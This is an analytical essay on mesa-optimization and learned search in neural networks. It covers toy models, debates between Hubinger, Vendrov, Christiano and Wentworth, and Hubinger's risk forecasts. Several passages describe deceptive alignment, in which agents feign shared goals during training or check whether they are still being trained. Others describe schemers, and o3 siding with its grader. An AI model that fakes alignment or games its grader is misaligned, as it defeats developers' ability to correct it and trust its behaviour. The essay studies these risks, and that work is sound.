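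Search can also compress a complicated policy. In a large maze, a general path-finder has a shorter description than a stored route, so a strong enough bias toward short descriptions would select the path-finder even if training used only that one maze. Search can't compress random noise, because no short procedure can reproduce it.

Training a model to predict people may also encourage search. People plan, so a model that predicts them may have to represent planning, and it could use the same mechanism for its own decisions. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could apply to any data people produce, which includes most of what language models train on.

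Gradient descent may not find a search procedure even where search would score best, because training moves in small steps and a partial search procedure may be no better than none. Memory helps because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to search. In 2019, a network that stored information between episodes was still hypothetical, but many AI agents now keep notes between sessions, which serves much the same purpose.

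"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicts learned search only under some conditions. Penalties on description length should favor mesa-optimizers, while penalties on running time should disfavor them. The paper also suggests that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system. It conjectures that a network would plausibly need something like an internal tree search to play chess well. That now seems partly right, since Leela's network looks a few moves ahead but also relies heavily on heuristics.

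### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of varied tasks with a simple formula. It uses four quantities:

- *N* is the number of different task instances, each of which requires a completely different policy.
- *P* is the total optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer applies during training.
- *x* is the optimization that the model itself applies at run time to the instance it faces.
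- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that the base optimizer has to use to produce a model capable of *x*.

The base optimizer uses the rest of *P* to tune the model's responses, and has to divide that tuning among all *N* instances. The model can direct all of its own search at one instance. The best amount of search is therefore

*x*\* = arg max over *x* of { (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* }

where *f*(*x*) can't be larger than *P*.

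Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*², so each extra bit of search is harder to produce than the last. With ten instances, the best *x* is 5, which takes 25 bits to produce and leaves 9,975 bits, enough for 997.5 bits of tuning per instance. With 1,000 instances, the best *x* is 100, the most that training can produce. Each instance then gets 100 bits from search and none from tuning, whereas tuning alone would provide only 10 bits each.

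The formula has no running cost. Hubinger and colleagues discuss time penalties separately and don't include one here, but it is easy to extend their model by subtracting a cost *c* for each bit of search:

*x*\* = arg max over *x* of { (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* − *cx* }

With *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* is *N*(1 − *c*)/2, up to the limit of 100:

| Instances (*N*) | Running cost (*c*) | Best *x* | Tuning per instance | Net total | Total from tuning alone |
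|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 or more | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a cost of 0.9, the best mixture of search and tuning is only slightly better than tuning alone. At a cost of 1 or more, the best *x* is zero however varied the tasks are, because no bit of search contributes more than its cost. Task diversity alone is therefore not enough to settle a forecast.

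*N* is also hard to determine for a real training set. If 1,000 instances fall into ten groups and one policy works for everything in a group, *N* is effectively 10 and heuristics again supply nearly everything. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number depends on how finely one divides the environment. A general-purpose language model may receive billions of different prompts, but many call for the same few thousand skills.

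The formula also assumes that training finds the best *x*. Suppose a search procedure doesn't work at all until the base optimizer has used 1,000 bits on the procedure's basic parts. With 1,000 instances and no penalty for running the search, the best result is about 95 bits per instance. But the total first falls from 10 bits per instance to 9 while the base optimizer builds those parts, so a process that accepts only improvements would stop at 10.

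### The objection that search wastes computation

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Description length ignores running time, and some short programs are very slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten items.

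Vendrov thinks people find the argument convincing because human programmers do look for short programs, which are easier to write and check. When training a neural network, however, developers fix the amount of computation in advance, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Vendrov's example is a network with 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion in total. If evaluating one plan takes 500 million of these operations, the network can compare at most ten plans, and comparing all ten would leave no computation for generating them. In the toy model, the penalty for running search corresponds to what better heuristics could have achieved with the same computation.

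Comparing more plans also brings diminishing returns. If the quality of plans follows a normal distribution and the model can score them perfectly, the best of ten plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a random one. The best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one before, so generating better plans may help more than comparing more of them.

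The gain is smaller still when the scores are wrong. *CriticJEPA* (2026) examined a planner in a simulated maze that used a learned model to predict its distance from the goal and adjusted its actions up to 90 times to reduce that distance. The extra adjustments mostly improved the prediction rather than the real outcome, because the planner had found actions that the model overrated. That search was built in rather than learned, but a network that searched against its own faulty predictions would have the same problem.

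Vendrov lists several exceptions. The argument applies only to search that compares candidates, so gradient descent could still produce a system that steers toward a goal in another way, as a thermostat does. Gradient descent might also favor search in domains with few regularities for more efficient heuristics to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Future training methods might compress networks much more strongly than current ones do.

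John Wentworth, a researcher who expects trained networks to develop general-purpose search, replied that efficient search breaks a problem into smaller ones and uses heuristics to rule out most possibilities, rather than comparing long lists of complete plans. Many of these heuristics don't depend on the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. The smaller problems are search problems too, so a model can reuse one general procedure for all of them. Wentworth argues that this makes general-purpose search compact and useful.

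Wentworth's argument answers Vendrov's point about the number of candidates better than the point about fixed computation. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so it can't reuse a procedure within a single pass unless training has built a copy of it into several layers. A recurrent network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning, can run the same weights repeatedly, so the argument is more persuasive for those systems.

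*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a position between the two. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper search and relies on heuristics, many of which come from years of searching with more time. It predicts that networks will contain a similar mixture of heuristics and partial search. If so, mesa-optimization would increase gradually as models improve, and researchers who look for a separate search module would probably not find one.

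The essay also makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will use heuristics instead of the standard step-by-step solution. Another is that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could play both. A commenter instead expected a network with enough layers to learn the standard knapsack solution.

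So far, the evidence mostly supports the middle position. Leela's mixture of look-ahead and caution is close to what the essay describes. The Sokoban network is closer to a clean planning procedure, but it is recurrent, and the essay says that more recurrence would weaken its arguments. Small transformers trained to find paths through graphs are harder to reconcile with the essay, because they learned a systematic method that worked in a single pass.

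The dispute is partly about which kinds of optimization matter. Another commenter on the essay described a 12-layer transformer that saw a few examples of an unfamiliar function in its input and predicted new values about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps. Some researchers count such learning as mesa-optimization because the transformer seems to reduce its prediction error internally. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish it from agentic mesa-optimization, in which a system plans actions toward a goal. Forecasters who don't make this distinction can agree that mesa-optimizers exist but expect very different behavior from them.

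### Would a speed penalty prevent the problem?

If running time counts against search, developers might hope to prevent dangerous mesa-optimizers by penalizing slow models. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano posed an idealized version of this problem using Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of simple gates, such as AND and OR, that turn an input into an output. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a planner that has its own goals and performs well only because doing so serves them.

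He suspected that it could not. Such a planner has to work out whether to perform well, and during training the answer is always yes. A circuit that skipped this reasoning and just performed well would be smaller. But this is hard to prove, because the planner's reasoning could be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient method could separate them.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit might still cause trouble if it does some learning of its own. He uses "deceptive" broadly, for a model that generalizes from training in a harmful way. The argument has four steps:

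1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them learns a policy for each task at run time. A task might, for example, supply some labeled images and ask for the label of a new one.
2. Suppose that on at least one task, this learning produces a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random.
4. A circuit's average score on the combined task is the same as its average over the original tasks, so the smallest circuit is also the same. It therefore still produces the deceptive policy on some inputs.

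The size limit applies to the whole circuit, not to the policies it finds. A fast method for finding policies won't necessarily find the fastest one, so the policy it finds might include the extra reasoning Christiano hoped to eliminate.

One commenter pointed out that the proof works for any property a circuit might have on one of the tasks, not just search or deception. The substantive claims are therefore the assumptions that the smallest circuit would learn at run time and that this learning could go wrong. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general but thought search made those assumptions plausible.

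Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn when it could contain the finished policies. Hubinger answered that storage grows with the number of tasks. If each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a learning procedure took 10 million, a circuit that learns would be smaller for more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table would eventually become too large, but still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. On this view, people use machine learning because they don't know those heuristics, and an ideal circuit would not need to discover them.

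Neither side has shown what the smallest circuit for a realistic set of tasks looks like. Training also doesn't search for that circuit. Vendrov notes in a comment that gradient descent keeps the amount of computation fixed and favors small weights. Hubinger concluded that a speed penalty can't guarantee safety by itself but might still be part of a solution.

The effect also depends on what developers penalize. A penalty on the number of tokens leaves the computation for each token unchanged. If that computation has room for a brief check of whether the model is still in training, the penalty creates no pressure to remove the check.

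### Searching and having the wrong goal

Whether a model searches and whether it pursues the wrong goal are separate questions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to red things. Both lead to the same behavior in training, but to different behavior if the doors are blue and other objects are red.

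Their example concerns a mesa-optimizer, but an agent that runs on heuristics could make the same mistake:

| | Learned to go to doors | Learned to go to red things |
|---|---|---|
| Plans routes | Reaches the blue door, even in an unfamiliar maze | Reaches a red object, even in an unfamiliar maze |
| Follows stored responses | Reaches the blue door if the maze is familiar enough | Heads for red objects, but may get stuck in an unfamiliar maze |

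Search mainly affects how well an agent can pursue the wrong target in new surroundings. A planner can get around obstacles that would stop an agent with fixed responses, so its mistakes may be harder to contain. But heuristics can also do serious harm, as when an X-ray classifier that has learned to detect chest drains misses untreated patients.

Evidence that a model doesn't rely on search is only weak evidence that its goals are right. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 30 percent chance of relying on search, and puts the chance of a wrong goal at 40 percent if it does and 30 percent if it doesn't, counting a consistently wrong heuristic as a wrong goal. The total chance of a wrong goal is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 33 percent. If new evidence halves the chance of search, the total falls only to 31.5 percent, though the likely severity of a wrong goal may fall much more.

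A consistent goal also doesn't require search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent goals, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues similarly that a model can behave as though it wants each action to earn a high return without working out how every time, because it can store most of the reasoning in advance. An amortized policy can therefore look much like a planner in familiar cases.

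Redwood Research calls a model a "fitness-seeker" if it aims at whatever leads training to reinforce or keep it, such as reward. A "schemer" does the same as a means to some further goal. A third kind of model has a jumble of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior. All three can score equally well in training, so a developer can't tell from the score which one they have.

Redwood Research suggests that selection might favor fitness-seekers over schemers because a schemer needs more reasoning. The schemer has to keep in mind that it should cooperate only while cooperation serves its further goal, and that part of its reasoning may degrade if training never exercises it. This is only limited reassurance, because gradient training tends to leave unused abilities in place unless something such as weight decay removes them.

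### Narrow models and single-pass models

Forecasters should normally expect a model trained on a narrow task to learn heuristics, especially if the same cases keep coming up or the developers limit its running time. But a narrow task can still include widely varying cases. Sokoban is a single game, yet its levels vary so much that planning helps a lot. Planning would help much less in a parcel sorter that sees the same few labels every day.

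If a narrow model learns to search, that search will probably work only in its own domain, as the Sokoban network's does. Such a network shows that training can produce search, but not that it will produce general-purpose search.

Models that produce an answer in a single pass will probably rely mostly on a combination of heuristics and shallow look-ahead, because their fixed number of layers limits how far they can search. This forecast is less certain for recurrent models, which can run the same procedure many times before acting. If a larger model gives better single-pass answers, that is weak evidence of deeper search, because larger networks can also store more and better heuristics.

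### Agents that reason in text

Several of the conditions from 2019 now favor search in agents that write out their reasoning. Writing gives these agents memory and more time to compute, and developers are willing to pay for long reasoning on difficult tasks. We should therefore expect these agents to search, with heuristics choosing most of the options they consider.

An agent can do general-purpose search without having a fixed objective of its own. A user can ask the same agent to fix a program and then to plan a holiday. Its search is general-purpose because it can take in a new goal, and that goal may come entirely from the instructions. If the agent had a learned objective, it would pursue that objective across many different instructions, as the late version of o3 did when it consistently sided with the grader.

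An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how it reaches its decisions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written reasoning barely reduced a model's performance. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests one reason. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and the grader secretly rewards approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Some rewarded attempts will happen to contain a particular argument, and training can reinforce that argument along with the decision even if it made no difference. The model may then keep writing text that looks like deliberation out of habit.

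Despite such findings, written search can help a model reach its answer, since models solved much longer route-finding problems when they wrote out the route. Forecasters should give more weight to written plans on tasks where the model fails without them.

Hubinger updated his forecast in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). In early 2024, he had estimated the chance that each of three routes to misalignment would prove catastrophic. He gave 5 to 10 percent to pretraining (learning to predict text) by itself, 10 to 15 percent to reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character the model already knows how to imitate, and 20 to 25 percent to extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks. By November 2025, he had lowered the figure for pretraining to 1 to 5 percent because larger models had kept behaving like predictors rather than agents.

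Long tasks remained Hubinger's greatest concern, and he regarded them as the original threat from 2019. Running a company for years, for instance, rewards an AI for gaining resources and influence. He argued that enough training of this kind would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would want to preserve their goals, so they would pretend to share the developers' goals during training, and training would then stop correcting their real ones. He thought developers had not yet done enough long-horizon training to test this, but were clearly moving toward it.

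A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* found this much less likely. They argued that pretraining leaves models with mostly harmless tendencies, and that overcoming these would take a great deal of selection, probably more than developers will ever apply. They also thought current AI is already evidence about the hard part of the problem, because it shows that "intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization".

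The two agree that reinforcement learning can select for harmful goals but disagree about how much reinforcement learning it would take. The Price equation gives the commenter some support, since rare strategies spread slowly at first. But their growth then speeds up, so a long period with little change would not rule out rapid change later. Developers could learn more by saving versions of an agent throughout its training on long tasks and checking whether later versions increasingly seek resources or influence without a reason in their instructions.
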